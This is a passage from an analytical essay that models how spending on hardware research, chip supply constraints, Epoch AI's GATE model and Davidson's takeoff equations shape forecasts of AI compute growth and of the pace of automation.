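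Nesov replied that he meant the 1.4-fold rate as an anchor for discussion and wasn't claiming confidence in it. He thought the number of transistors on a chip had mostly stopped growing, but that computing power per dollar had kept improving, perhaps now through better ways of packaging chips together. He agreed that the slowdown would be worse if this trend failed too. When Todd pressed him, Nesov added that chip research takes many years to produce results, so the 2030s might still benefit from the boom of the 2020s. He was less sure that spending drives the trend as strongly as Todd assumed.

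A third participant, posting as romeo, tried to estimate the trend from its components. Performance per unit of chip area had been growing about 1.35-fold a year, with 1.25-fold coming from denser transistors and only 1.1-fold from Nvidia's designs. If AGI has not arrived by 2045, romeo expects performance per area to grow 1.25-fold a year on average. Cheaper manufacturing and a gradual fall in Nvidia's profit margin would multiply that by another 1.1, bringing the total back to about 1.4-fold a year.

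Todd answered that growing research budgets had paid for the denser transistors, and that most future growth in those budgets would come from AI chips. He conceded that mobile phones and other products might fund enough research to keep the trend going. Nesov objected to a different part of the estimate, the gain from removing Nvidia's margin. He put that margin at only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so removing all of it would buy a third more computing power, less than the fourfold gain romeo expected on the chips themselves.

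### What a flat research budget does

In the growth model, Todd is right about the direction of the effect, but it is much slower than "near zero" suggests. A flat budget adds the same amount to cumulative research input every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total:

growth rate of FLOP per dollar = r × yearly budget ÷ cumulative research input

Suppose the budget stays at $130 billion a year once cumulative research spending reaches $2 trillion, roughly the position in 2026. With r at 5.2, FLOP per dollar at first grows at a continuously compounded 34% a year, which matches Nesov's 1.4-fold. The first doubling costs about $285 billion and takes 2.2 years. After ten flat years, cumulative spending is $3.3 trillion and growth has slowed to 20% a year, so the next doubling costs about $470 billion and takes 3.6 years. The growth rate falls to half its initial value after about 15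 years, when spending since the plateau began equals all the spending before it, and would take most of a century to fall to 5%.

Over the first decade, chips improve about 13-fold per dollar, compared with 29-fold on Nesov's trend. The end of growth in chip purchases has a larger effect, cutting the growth of the largest training system from 127% a year to 34% almost at once. Flat research takes away another 14 percentage points over the following ten years. This effect accumulates, however, so Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase would take about 51 years instead of 22, even if r never declined.

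The disagreement nearly disappears in Nesov's revised scenario, in which investment grows about 10% a year. If research spending grew 72% as fast as chip spending, as Nvidia's did during the boom, it would grow about 7% a year, just enough to sustain 34% growth in FLOP per dollar. Todd's objection therefore depends on budgets staying flat or falling. A fall would slow progress more than a plateau, because the formula makes progress proportional to the current budget. If a slump halved research spending, the rate of chip improvement would also halve, after any lag between research and new products.

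A plateau could add years to takeoff. The estimates here use Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute and assume that spending on chips is flat throughout, software efficiency grows 31% a year as in the earlier example, and AI does none of the research. Takeoff would last about 14 years if chips kept improving at 34% a year, and about 17 if spending on hardware research were also flat. Freezing research spending adds three years in this case because takeoff is already slow, but only about one year in the median boom case. Both takeoffs would be shorter if AI automated some of the research, and longer if software progress slowed, which is likely if money is short.

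### Forecasts that assume slower growth

Several other forecasts from 2025 and 2026 also expect growth in computing power to slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower growth after about 2028. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that larger projects take longer to build and so delay the evidence that investors want before they spend more. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy will slow growth in the near future. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that gains from more computation depend on exponentially growing inputs, which can't go on forever, and he expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

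| Forecast | How it treats chip progress | How far the slowdown moves its dates |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov | Extrapolated at 1.4-fold a year | Second 2,000-fold increase takes until 2045–2050 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Extrapolated at the 2018–2025 rate | AI that does one-month tasks comes 4 years later at 50% reliability, 7 years later at 80% |
| Epoch AI | Not modelled | A trillion-dollar cluster slips from about 2030 to about 2035 |
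| AI Futures Project | Part of an assumed path for computing power | Full automation of coding comes 9 years later if growth stops in 2027, about 1 year later if it stops in 2029 |
| Ord, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* | No model | No dates |

None of these forecasts makes chip progress depend on research spending, so they all leave out the effect that worried Todd. If he is right, the delays they predict are too short.

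The omission is easiest to see in the work of Whitfill and colleagues. They forecast the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. They assume that it depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need computing power. Because the time horizon and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of the time horizon. Adding human researchers to the model makes the reduction slightly smaller, about 45%. A slowdown in chip improvement would therefore directly slow the forecast growth of the time horizon, and it would matter most after 2028, when spending contributes less to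 the growth of computing power.

The paper tests its theory by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in each family use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at similar rates in both families, with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, AI that can do one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two. The paper doesn't treat this test as decisive, and newer data fit the theory less well. The forecast used a time-horizon doubling time of seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Unless computing power also began to grow more than twice as fast, growth in time horizons is not strictly proportional to growth in computing power. The faster doubling also means that the forecast's calendar dates are probably too late,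 though a slowdown could still cause a long delay.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the effect of a plateau depends heavily on when it begins. The figures in the table come from one developer's settings, under which AI fully automates coding in 2030. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, that date moves to 2039. If growth stops two years later, the date moves only to early 2031, because most of the necessary computing power is already in place. The later stop still lengthens the time from automated coding to superintelligence from 1.3 years to about four. Other uncertain inputs matter as much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the same milestone from 2028 to 2049.

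Epoch AI's argument concerns investment alone. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one or two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of waiting, though it acknowledges that the true figure could be half that and that a determined government could build faster. According to its report *AI 2030*, exponential growth could feasibly continue to 2030, and a change in investor sentiment is among the most credible reasons it might not. The two positions are compatible if growth continues for a few years but at a declining rate.

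### What could carry progress for some years

Chips would probably keep improving at close to the old pace for the first few years of a plateau, because companies would still be releasing designs they had paid for during the boom. The growth model shows a similar effect even without a lag. If research spending grows 17% a year until 2029 and then stays flat, the budget is so large relative to past research that FLOP per dollar at first grows 45% a year. That growth rate takes almost four more years to slow to the 34% in the example above. This supports Nesov's suggestion that chips could keep improving well in the early 2030s even if spending had stopped growing.

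Lower prices would help too. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects computing power per dollar to rise unusually fast before 2030, partly because of research already under way and partly because Nvidia's margins will mostly disappear. Losing those margins could cut the cost of data centres with Nvidia chips by 30% to 60%, equal to between one and three years of improvement at 1.4-fold a year. Nesov later put the cut at a quarter, which equals less than one year of improvement. The gain would come only once, and it would take money from Nvidia, which funds much of the research, although Nvidia's profits in 2026 were high enough to absorb a large cut.

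Specialisation, which Davidson expected to matter most in the short run, looks like a smaller source of further gains. If romeo's breakdown is right, design contributed only about a third of recent growth in performance per area, and the rest came from manufacturing research, which costs more and serves many kinds of chip. AI data centres account for only a little over a third of chip revenue, so manufacturing research could keep growing even if AI spending plateaus. Kressel likewise argues in *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay published by the OECD, that fears of stagnating computing power are premature even though transistors are nearing the limits of shrinking.

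Better software could offset a spending plateau more than any of these. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently made training about 3.5 times more efficient each year, though their range runs from about 2 to 37. A developer with a fixed number of chips can also give more of them to training and run each training job for longer. It is unclear how long algorithms would keep improving without more chips for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress adjusts within months while computing power is growing fast, and somewhat more slowly in a slowdown. The commenter who expects Nvidia's margins to fall guesses, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if all hiring and growth in computing power stopped, because companies would learn to use what they had more efficiently.

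A plateau in AI spending could come too late to matter. According to the AI Futures Project, updating Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with recent data on computing power and algorithms moves its median date for AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s. On that timeline, a plateau that began in 2029 would have little time to slow chip improvement before AGI arrived. It would matter far more if AGI needed another thousandfold increase in effective compute, because slower growth in hardware research would then have a decade or more to take effect.

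## GATE, a model in which investment is chosen

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), released in March 2025, derives spending from its expected payoff, whereas Davidson and the forecasters who expect a plateau decide in advance how spending will grow and where it will stop. In the model, an imaginary "social planner" controls the whole world economy, knows how AI will develop, and picks the spending path that gives households the best stream of consumption over time.

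### How the planner divides world output

Each year the planner splits world output five ways, subject to one limit:

consumption + ordinary capital + chips + hardware research + software research ≤ world output

*GATE* has no other cap on hardware research, so in principle the planner could spend all of world output on it. The planner spends less than that because each additional research dollar achieves less than the last, and because households give up consumption to pay for it. By default, the planner discounts the future at 5% a year and values an additional dollar 63% less each time a person's consumption doubles. Fast growth therefore discourages investment somewhat, because people would be saving for a time when they will be much richer.

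A computer finds the best plan by starting from a guess and improving it step by step. This search can go wrong for some inputs, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the result persists. It also describes the outputs as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions, not its own predictions.

### From research spending to better chips

GATE uses a semi-endogenous equation like Davidson's, but writes it in terms of the yearly research budget:

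growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| H | Operations per year that a dollar of hardware buys | 10^18 at the start |
| I | Yearly hardware research spending | $100 billion at the start |
| λ | How much a larger budget speeds up progress | 0.14 |
| φ | How much harder progress gets as chips improve | 0.0769 |
| θ | A constant that fits the equation to the current pace | 0.192 |
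| Λ | A brake that falls from 1 to 0 as chips approach physical limits | 1 at the start |

The brake Λ is the fraction of the orders of magnitude between the starting level and the physical limit that still remain. The default limit is 10^23 operations per year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the starting level. With these values, FLOP per dollar initially grows at 27.5% a year and doubles every two and a half years.

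The default for φ is uncertain because the documentation for the public version contradicts the paper. Epoch AI lists λ as 0.14 and the ratio λ/φ as 5.2 instead of the paper's 1.8, so φ would be about 0.027. Away from physical limits, long-run growth in FLOP per dollar would then be almost three times as high for the same growth in research spending.

Over the first decade or so, λ matters more. When λ is 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up chip progress by only 10%. The next table, calculated from the equation with the paper's values, shows what happens if the budget jumps to a new level and stays there.

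| Yearly hardware research | Share of $110 trillion | Initial growth of FLOP per dollar | Years to a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.09% | 28% | 10.3 |
| $200 billion | 0.18% | 30% | 9.3 |
| $1.1 trillion | 1% | 38% | 7.3 |
| $3.3 trillion | 3% | 45% | 6.3 |
| $11 trillion | 10% | 53% | 5.3 |

In GATE, raising spending from 1% to 3% of world output cuts the time to a tenfold improvement from seven years to six. Davidson's formula, without duplicated work, gives the same improvement about nine months after a jump to 1%. Almost all of this disagreement comes from λ, the number that most restrains chip research in GATE, and the evidence for GATE's value is thin. Epoch AI started with 0.4, an estimate for programmers' work on the chess program Stockfish, because that case had by far the best data, and then made a rough correction for rising pay.

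Progress also gets more expensive over time. After a tenfold improvement, φ has slowed progress by 16% and the physical limit by another 20%. The planner would have to spend about 17 times the original budget to restore the original pace. These rising costs limit spending, as a ceiling does in Davidson's model.

### The cost of building quickly

GATE treats purchases of chips differently. Chip factories and their suppliers can't expand overnight, so the price of additional computing power rises steeply with the speed of expansion. Economists call this an adjustment cost. GATE's formula is:

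I_Q = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I_q × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

Here I_Q is what the planner pays, I_q is what the same chips would cost without a rush, and Q is the existing stock of computing power in operations per year. The adjustment timescale a is two years by default, roughly the time from starting to build a chip factory to producing chips in it. The exponent χ, 4 by default, sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI chose a value well above the 2 it uses for ordinary capital because the chip supply chain is harder to expand, but it didn't estimate the figure from data.

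The table shows what the default settings imply. Each year 30% of the chip stock wears out, so the stock grows only if the planner adds more than that.

| Chips added each year, as a share of the stock | Growth of the stock | Cost compared with no rush |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 20% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 70% | 10 times |
| 200% | 170% | 39 times |

In GATE, even replacing worn-out chips costs more than twice the basic price. This is hard to interpret, since an industry that only replaces its products isn't rushing. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, called some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, but thought that writing down specific formulas gave other researchers something useful to argue about.

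GATE has no adjustment cost for research. The planner can multiply the research budget in a single year, a jump that Davidson's model leaves out. The low λ stands in for the difficulty of hiring and equipping so many people, but it applies equally to fast and slow expansion. A budget that grows thirtyfold over 20 years, with time to train engineers, gets the same poor return per dollar as one that grows thirtyfold at once. An adjustment cost on research would describe the problem better, because it would fade once the workforce had caught up.

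The adjustment cost on chips also raises the payoff to research. A chip that does twice as much per dollar halves the total cost of a given addition to the world's computing power, including the extra cost of adding it quickly.

### From computing power to output

Software research follows an equation of the same form, with a ratio λ/φ of 1.25 in the documentation. Its default starting pace looks too fast. Epoch AI wanted software efficiency to double every 16 months and converted this to growth of 70% a year. But the equation uses a continuous rate, and at a continuous rate of 70% a year, efficiency doubles every 12 months.

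The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. By default, AI can do every economically useful task once its training reaches 10^36.5 effective operations, a figure taken from Cotra's Bio Anchors report. The largest training run at the start is 5 × 10^25, about 10.8 orders of magnitude smaller. Letting a model work for longer on each problem can substitute for up to 2.5 of those orders of magnitude, so training must grow by at least the other 8.3.

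The share of tasks that AI can automate starts at about 10%. It begins to rise when effective compute is about six orders of magnitude below the level needed for full automation, and then rises by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase. Going from 20% to 100% takes about 5.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, compared with four in Davidson's best guess. GATE's tasks include physical work, which Davidson's definition of takeoff leaves out, and the model assumes that AI can do this work without robots.

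Once AI can do a task, the planner can run "digital workers" on it. The easiest task needs 10^15 operations a year per worker, and the hardest needs 10^24. At the starting value of H and with no software progress, a digital worker for the hardest task would need about $1 million of chips. Better chips therefore make more digital workers worth running, as well as letting AI do the task sooner.

Human and digital labour then combine with ordinary capital to produce output:

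output = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, A is a constant, and T is all labour combined across tasks. Tasks complement one another in T, so the ones that AI can't do limit the total. If AI could supply unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and people moved to the other 70%, T would be about 2.5 times what it would be without AI. That is enough for several years of very fast growth, and the higher output gives the planner more to invest in chips and research.

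### What the default run shows

Epoch AI published two sets of results from *GATE*'s default settings. The first appeared in the model's March 2025 announcement, and the second appeared three months later in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025).

| Result | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI investment at the start | 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year | 24%, or $25 trillion in 2025 |
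| Investment in computing supply | May exceed 10% of world output | No figure |
| Economic growth | 2 to 20 times the usual 3% while automation proceeds | 23% in 2027 |
| Automation | Most tasks automatable within two decades | No date |

In the June results, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI has automated 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho consider the figure for 2027 extremely unlikely. The investment figure has already proved wrong as a prediction, since world chip sales for all purposes came to about $800 billion in 2025, around 3% of what the planner would have spent on AI.

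The published results don't give a number for hardware research alone, but the equations allow a rough estimate. The planner should increase research until another dollar of it saves exactly a dollar's worth of chip spending, after discounting. If growth rates are steady, this happens when:

hardware research ÷ chip spending = λ × g ÷ (required return + fade − growth of chip spending)

Here g is the growth rate of FLOP per dollar, about 45% with a research budget of $3.3 trillion. "Fade" is the rate at which the benefit of a discovery shrinks because the discovery makes later progress harder, about 7% a year. The required return is 5% plus 1.45 times the growth of consumption per person. Hardware research comes to 30% of chip spending if consumption and chip spending both grow at 20% a year, and 47% if both grow at 3%. With chip spending at 10% of world output, the planner would therefore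 put roughly 3% to 5% of world output into hardware research near the start of the run.

That is as much as Davidson's older ceiling of 3% or more. It is also two to four times the share of revenue that the chip industry spent on research when he collected his data. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because growth rates in GATE are far from steady. The share would also fall over time. Halfway to the physical limit, the same research budget produces much slower progress, so the formula gives only about 10% to 20% of chip spending.

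The result depends heavily on λ. With λ at 0.4, Epoch AI's figure before the correction for pay, the planner would spend more on hardware research than on chips. Choosing investment by optimisation therefore replaces the arbitrary ceiling with a dependence on λ, which is harder to see and not much better supported.

### Weaker incentives and the date of automation

Epoch AI added three optional features to make the model less extreme. One is an "R&D wedge", meant to reflect that companies earn only part of the benefit from their research. Another makes the planner unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. The last prevents people from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs.

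| Settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Default | Initial AI investment is 24% of world output |
| R&D wedge of 10 | Initial investment barely changes |
| Wedge, plus a 50% belief that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks | Initial investment is about 15% |
| Both, plus no movement of workers between tasks | Growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and above 30% around full automation |

The wedge probably has so little effect because Epoch AI defined it so that the planner acts as if only a tenth of the research money entered the equation. With λ at 0.14, this slows chip progress by 28%, and by the estimate above it would reduce hardware research by about a fifth for a given level of chip spending. A company that earned only a tenth of the benefit from its research would cut its spending by 90% or more. The paper's formula for the wedge also omits a division by the size of the wedge,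 and as printed it would make additional research look more rewarding instead of less. The run with the wedge is therefore poor evidence that weak private incentives don't matter.

The run with uncertainty is more informative, since a planner who thinks AI might stall after automating 30% of tasks invests much less. But full automation always turns out to be possible in these runs, so they show how uncertainty delays investment but not what would happen if AI did stall.

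None of the published runs shows how the date of automation changes with the returns to research. The closest is a remark in the announcement that most tasks become automatable within two decades even with modest returns to hardware and software research. Epoch AI's documentation lists these returns among the most important parameters, along with the compute needed for full automation and the range over which automation rises.

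A simple calculation suggests that the level of hardware research spending, at least, has little effect on the date of full automation. Suppose that the stock of chips and software efficiency together add 100% a year to the growth of effective compute, and that training takes a constant share. If hardware research is 1% of world output, FLOP per dollar adds another 38% a year, and the remaining 8.3 orders of magnitude take 13.8 years. If it is 3%, FLOP per dollar adds 45%, and the time falls to 13.2 years. Tripling the research budget therefore brings full automation forward by about seven months. All these growth rates would slow in practice, so the dates are too early, but the difference is small because λ is low.

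Epoch AI promised a sensitivity analysis and a longer technical paper on the model's predictions. A search found neither of these, nor a second version of the model. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* describes the original release.

### A fixed ceiling compared with an optimising investor

Davidson's ceiling is arbitrary, though easy to understand and change. GATE explains every dollar of investment, but it assumes that one decision-maker can see decades ahead and make everyone else pay, and chip companies can do neither.

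Potlogea and Ho argue that the gap between the planner's $25 trillion and actual spending is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner could justify a huge upfront cost. They list other explanations for the gap, including fear of regulation or special taxes, uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work, and the possibility that investors can see something the model leaves out. The last explanation deserves the most weight, because the planner's figure is more than 30 times the world's total chip sales, and the model is likelier to be missing obstacles than every investor is to be mistaken at once.

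Golub pointed out that private companies may spend too much on research, not too little, if the market is winner-take-all, because each wants the monopoly profits for itself. They also ignore harms to others that a planner would consider, such as those from AI that helps people make biological weapons. GATE leaves out both effects. Golub suggested adding taxes and subsidies to the model to see how much these distortions would change its results, and thought this would be fairly easy.

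The GATE paper acknowledges that the model also leaves out competition between companies, shortages of training data, and technological progress outside AI. The model holds fixed how well human and AI labour complement each other. Golub thinks that letting this vary could change the results considerably, since AI that starts by assisting skilled workers may later replace or supervise them. Potlogea and Ho report that sceptics criticise the model for ignoring the slow spread of technology and the need for robots, while some AI researchers find it too conservative because it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly without matching growth in the economy.

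For the first years of a boom, preset growth rates fit the evidence better than optimisation does. Nvidia's research budget grew more slowly than its sales, whereas GATE's planner would immediately raise world spending on hardware research about thirtyfold. GATE is more useful for judging how much spending would be worthwhile. If AI can eventually do most work, its equations suggest that a world able to coordinate could gain from putting several percent of its output into chip research, even with a low λ. In that case, low returns on research are unlikely to be what keeps spending below 1% of output. It is more plausible that skilled people are scarce or that chip companies can't capture the gains.

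## When AI does the chip research

A ceiling on research spending makes most sense while research depends on scarce specialists. If AI could do their work, research labour would get cheaper every year, but laboratories, machines and test production would still cost money and take time.

### AI labour in Davidson's equation

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* combines three inputs to hardware research:

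research input = K^0.3 × L^(0.7 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.7 × f)

K is physical equipment, L is human labour, and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. The variable f is the share of cognitive tasks in chip research that AI does. When f is one, human labour drops out of the equation.

The exponent of 0.3 on equipment comes from data on research in general, where labour accounts for 65% to 90% of spending, depending on how one classifies certain costs. Davidson had no separate figure for chip research, which probably needs more equipment than most fields.

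In the Full Takeoff Model, training AI that can do a research task is nearly always harder than finding enough chips to run it. Davidson's central estimate is that AGI needs about 10^17 operations a second with 2020 algorithms, which would take roughly 100 H100 chips costing $4 million in total. He also assumes that AGI does about 60 times as much research as a person, so replacing one human researcher would take around $67,000 of chips. He estimates that chip research employs between 160,000 and 1.6 million people. The chips to replace all of them would cost $11 billion to $110 billion, and less with newer algorithms. The industry could easily afford that, so once suitable AI existed, money would hardly limit how many AI researchers it could run.

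### When AI overtakes human budgets

Davidson expects human budgets for chip research to grow 17% a year after the wake-up. In his equation, AI adds 0.7 × f × the growth rate of effective compute to the growth rate of research input, where f is the share of cognitive tasks AI does. If effective compute grows 100% a year and AI does 25% of the tasks, AI adds 17.5 percentage points. He therefore concludes that AI becomes the main source of growth in research input when it has automated about a quarter of cognitive tasks.

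This comparison slightly understates AI's role, because human budgets matter less as AI takes over tasks. Correcting for that lowers the crossover to 21%, but bottlenecks raise it again. Davidson also gets 25% for software research, and guesses that about 35% is more realistic there after allowing for both effects. The crossover is also later if effective compute grows more slowly, or if human budgets grow faster than 17%.

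Takeoff starts at 20% automation, so AI would become the main source of growth in research input near the beginning of takeoff. The table shows what freezing research spending would do at different stages, according to the equation.

| Share of cognitive tasks done by AI | Growth of research input if human budgets grow 17% | If spending on people and equipment is frozen | If spending on computing for AI researchers is frozen too |
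|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| 75% | 61% | 53% | 29% |
| 100% | 75% | 70% | 39% |

A freeze stops all growth in research when people do all the work, but removes only five of the 75 percentage points of growth when AI does it. This assumes the ceiling excludes the computing that AI researchers run on, as Davidson's 17% does. The last column uses a stricter ceiling that also covers computing. Research still grows under that ceiling, because the same money rents better chips each year and the algorithms run on them improve. The column assumes these two improvements add up to 56% a year, as in the example in the first section.

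The table treats AI's share of tasks in chip research as equal to its share in the economy. The Full Takeoff Model allows for research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, but chip manufacturing could be an exception. A few companies keep much of the necessary knowledge secret, so an AI system trained on public text would lack it until one of them supplied the data.

### Laboratories and equipment

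Davidson's equation also assumes that researchers can make up for missing equipment fairly well. With equipment fixed, a thousand times more cognitive labour produces 126 times more research, and adding more labour raises research without limit. That is hard to believe in a field where engineers have to test new processes on real silicon.

The simulation itself uses a more flexible formula, known as a CES production function, as *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains. For equipment and cognitive labour, it can take this form:

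research input = [0.3 × K^ρ + 0.7 × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

N is all cognitive labour, human and AI, and both inputs are measured relative to their starting levels. The parameter ρ determines how easily labour can replace equipment, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of one gives Davidson's simpler equation. If the elasticity is below one, research can't grow past a certain point without more equipment.

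The next table shows how much research increases when cognitive labour grows and equipment stays the same.

| Cognitive labour | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.67 (ρ = −0.5) | Elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 5.0 times | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 25 times | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 126 times | 9.6 times | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 11 times | 3.3 times |

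With an elasticity of 0.67, unlimited AI labour would raise research 11-fold, as much as raising the industry's $80 billion budget to about $890 billion at current pay, which is roughly the 1% ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would match a budget of only $270 billion. The gain is also much smaller before AI can do every cognitive task. If AI did unlimited amounts of a quarter of the tasks and people moved to the others, research would increase by at most 76% with an elasticity of 0.67.

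When labour is abundant and equipment is scarce, the ceiling on spending matters again, because the money has to buy equipment. With a thousand times more labour and an elasticity of 0.67, another doubling of AI researchers adds 4% to research, while doubling the equipment adds almost 90%. If AI did all the cognitive work, nearly the whole human research budget could go on equipment, and raising the ceiling from 1% to 3% of world output would triple what the industry could buy. That would add only 39% to research in Davidson's simpler equation, but it could almost triple research if equipment were the bottleneck.

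Davidson expects bottlenecks to restrict research much less than they restrict the economy as a whole. He thinks billions of copies of the smartest minds, running at 100 times human speed, could accelerate research a great deal with today's technology but couldn't increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much. This is convincing for software and for chip design, which engineers do mostly on computers. It is less convincing for manufacturing research, which accounts for about two thirds of recent gains in performance per chip area, according to romeo's breakdown.

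There are no good data on the elasticity for chip research. Better AI might also plan experiments more carefully or simulate some of them, which would let labour replace more equipment than it can now.

### Delays that more researchers can't remove

Some research steps have to happen one after another, because researchers need to know how the last experiment turned out. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes this point about AI research in general.

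Suppose a round of test chip production takes four months. A company can learn from only three rounds a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or a billion. It can test more ideas in each round if it has enough equipment, and AI can choose better ideas to test, but neither makes the round finish sooner.

The results also take time to reach AI systems, because factories have to make the new chips, and some designs need new manufacturing equipment first. Suppose factories produce half as much computing power each year as the world has at the start, and 30% of the existing stock wears out annually. If a new design doubles the computing power of every chip produced, the world has 42% more computing power after one year than it would with the old design, and 63% more after two. A software improvement of the same size would double the output of the whole stock at once.

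### When better chips speed up chip research

Better chips can run more AI researchers, who can then design still better chips. The process speeds up if each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes less time than the one before. Davidson gives the condition for this when AI does all the cognitive work:

r × 0.7 > 1

Suppose r is 5.2, and spending on equipment and on computing for AI researchers is fixed. A doubling of FLOP per dollar doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies yearly research input by 2 to the power 0.7, a 62% increase. The next doubling requires 14% more research than the last, so it takes 70% as long. If r is 1.43, the extra research input and the extra difficulty cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. If r is lower, each doubling takes longer than the last.

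Davidson's value of r gives 3.6, far above the threshold, but r will probably be lower by the time AI can do the research, because chips will be closer to their physical limits. If the limit is 10^25 operations per dollar, progress in the Full Takeoff Model stops accelerating once chips are roughly 30,000 times better than at the start. If the limit is 10^23, the default in *GATE*, that happens at roughly 1,000 times. Either limit leaves room for a large acceleration, but part of the improvement would come before AI had automated chip research.

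5.2 may also be too high for this purpose for another reason. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips have long powered better chip design tools. Computers therefore contributed to some of the past progress. Davidson credits all of that progress to research spending, so adding AI labour on top may count part of the same effect twice.

*GATE*'s lower value of 1.8 would only just pass the test, at 1.3. Most of the difference between 1.8 and 5.2 comes from *GATE*'s correction for the rising pay of scarce researchers. That correction makes little sense for AI labour that gets cheaper.

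A shortage of equipment could end the acceleration sooner. With an elasticity of 0.67, doublings stop getting faster once cognitive labour has grown about 100 times more than equipment if r is 5.2, or about 50 times more if r is 4. This still allows a substantial burst of progress, after which the pace depends on how quickly the industry can add laboratories and machines.

### Forethought's three feedback loops

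*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers three ways in which AI could improve AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill wrote it at Forethought, a research organisation, and call it a rough research note.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Estimate of r | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and synthetic data | Around 1, possibly higher | About 50% |
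| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | About 4, or somewhat lower | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building the factories | Above 1 | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues start their estimate of r for chip technology from Davidson's earlier figure of about 5. They assume cognitive labour supplies 60% of research input, which reduces r to 3. Better chips allow developers to train more capable AI as well as run more of it, so they double the estimate to 6. They then lower it to 4 because easy discoveries run out. They would lower it further to reflect the view of experts who think current chip technology is close to fundamental limits, but they still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

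The doubling deserves some caution because a developer has to buy the new chips and complete a larger training run before benefiting from more capable AI, which adds another delay. Without the doubling, the same adjustments would give an r of about 2. That is still above one, but a shortage of equipment or physical limits could much more easily push it below one. Odds of 65% seem reasonable given how much of the estimate depends on judgement.

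The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can do all the physical work, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories. Any improvement in robot technology would increase output further. Scarce raw materials could slow the process, though innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages.

A ceiling on research spending doesn't restrict this third loop, because building factories isn't research. Robots could also build laboratories and test equipment, which would ease the bottleneck that AI researchers can't remove by thinking. But the robots would have to be good enough to do this work, and existing factories would have to make the first ones.

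Davidson and colleagues give about a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops together would sustain acceleration, and about 90% for all three loops. The loops reinforce one another, so their values of r add together. The estimates leave out regulation and other human decisions that could slow progress, so the overall chances are lower.

Economic growth adds another loop: AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with links between research sectors. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that growth in the equations becomes infinite, which physical limits would prevent in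 reality. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. A spending ceiling set as a share of output wouldn't break the economic loop either, because the permitted budget would rise with the economy.

### Evidence from AI research in 2026

These arguments concern AI that can do most research by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026 by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, estimates how close current systems are to "self-sustaining acceleration". This means that progress in AI capabilities would speed up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

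They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The condition multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed one:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

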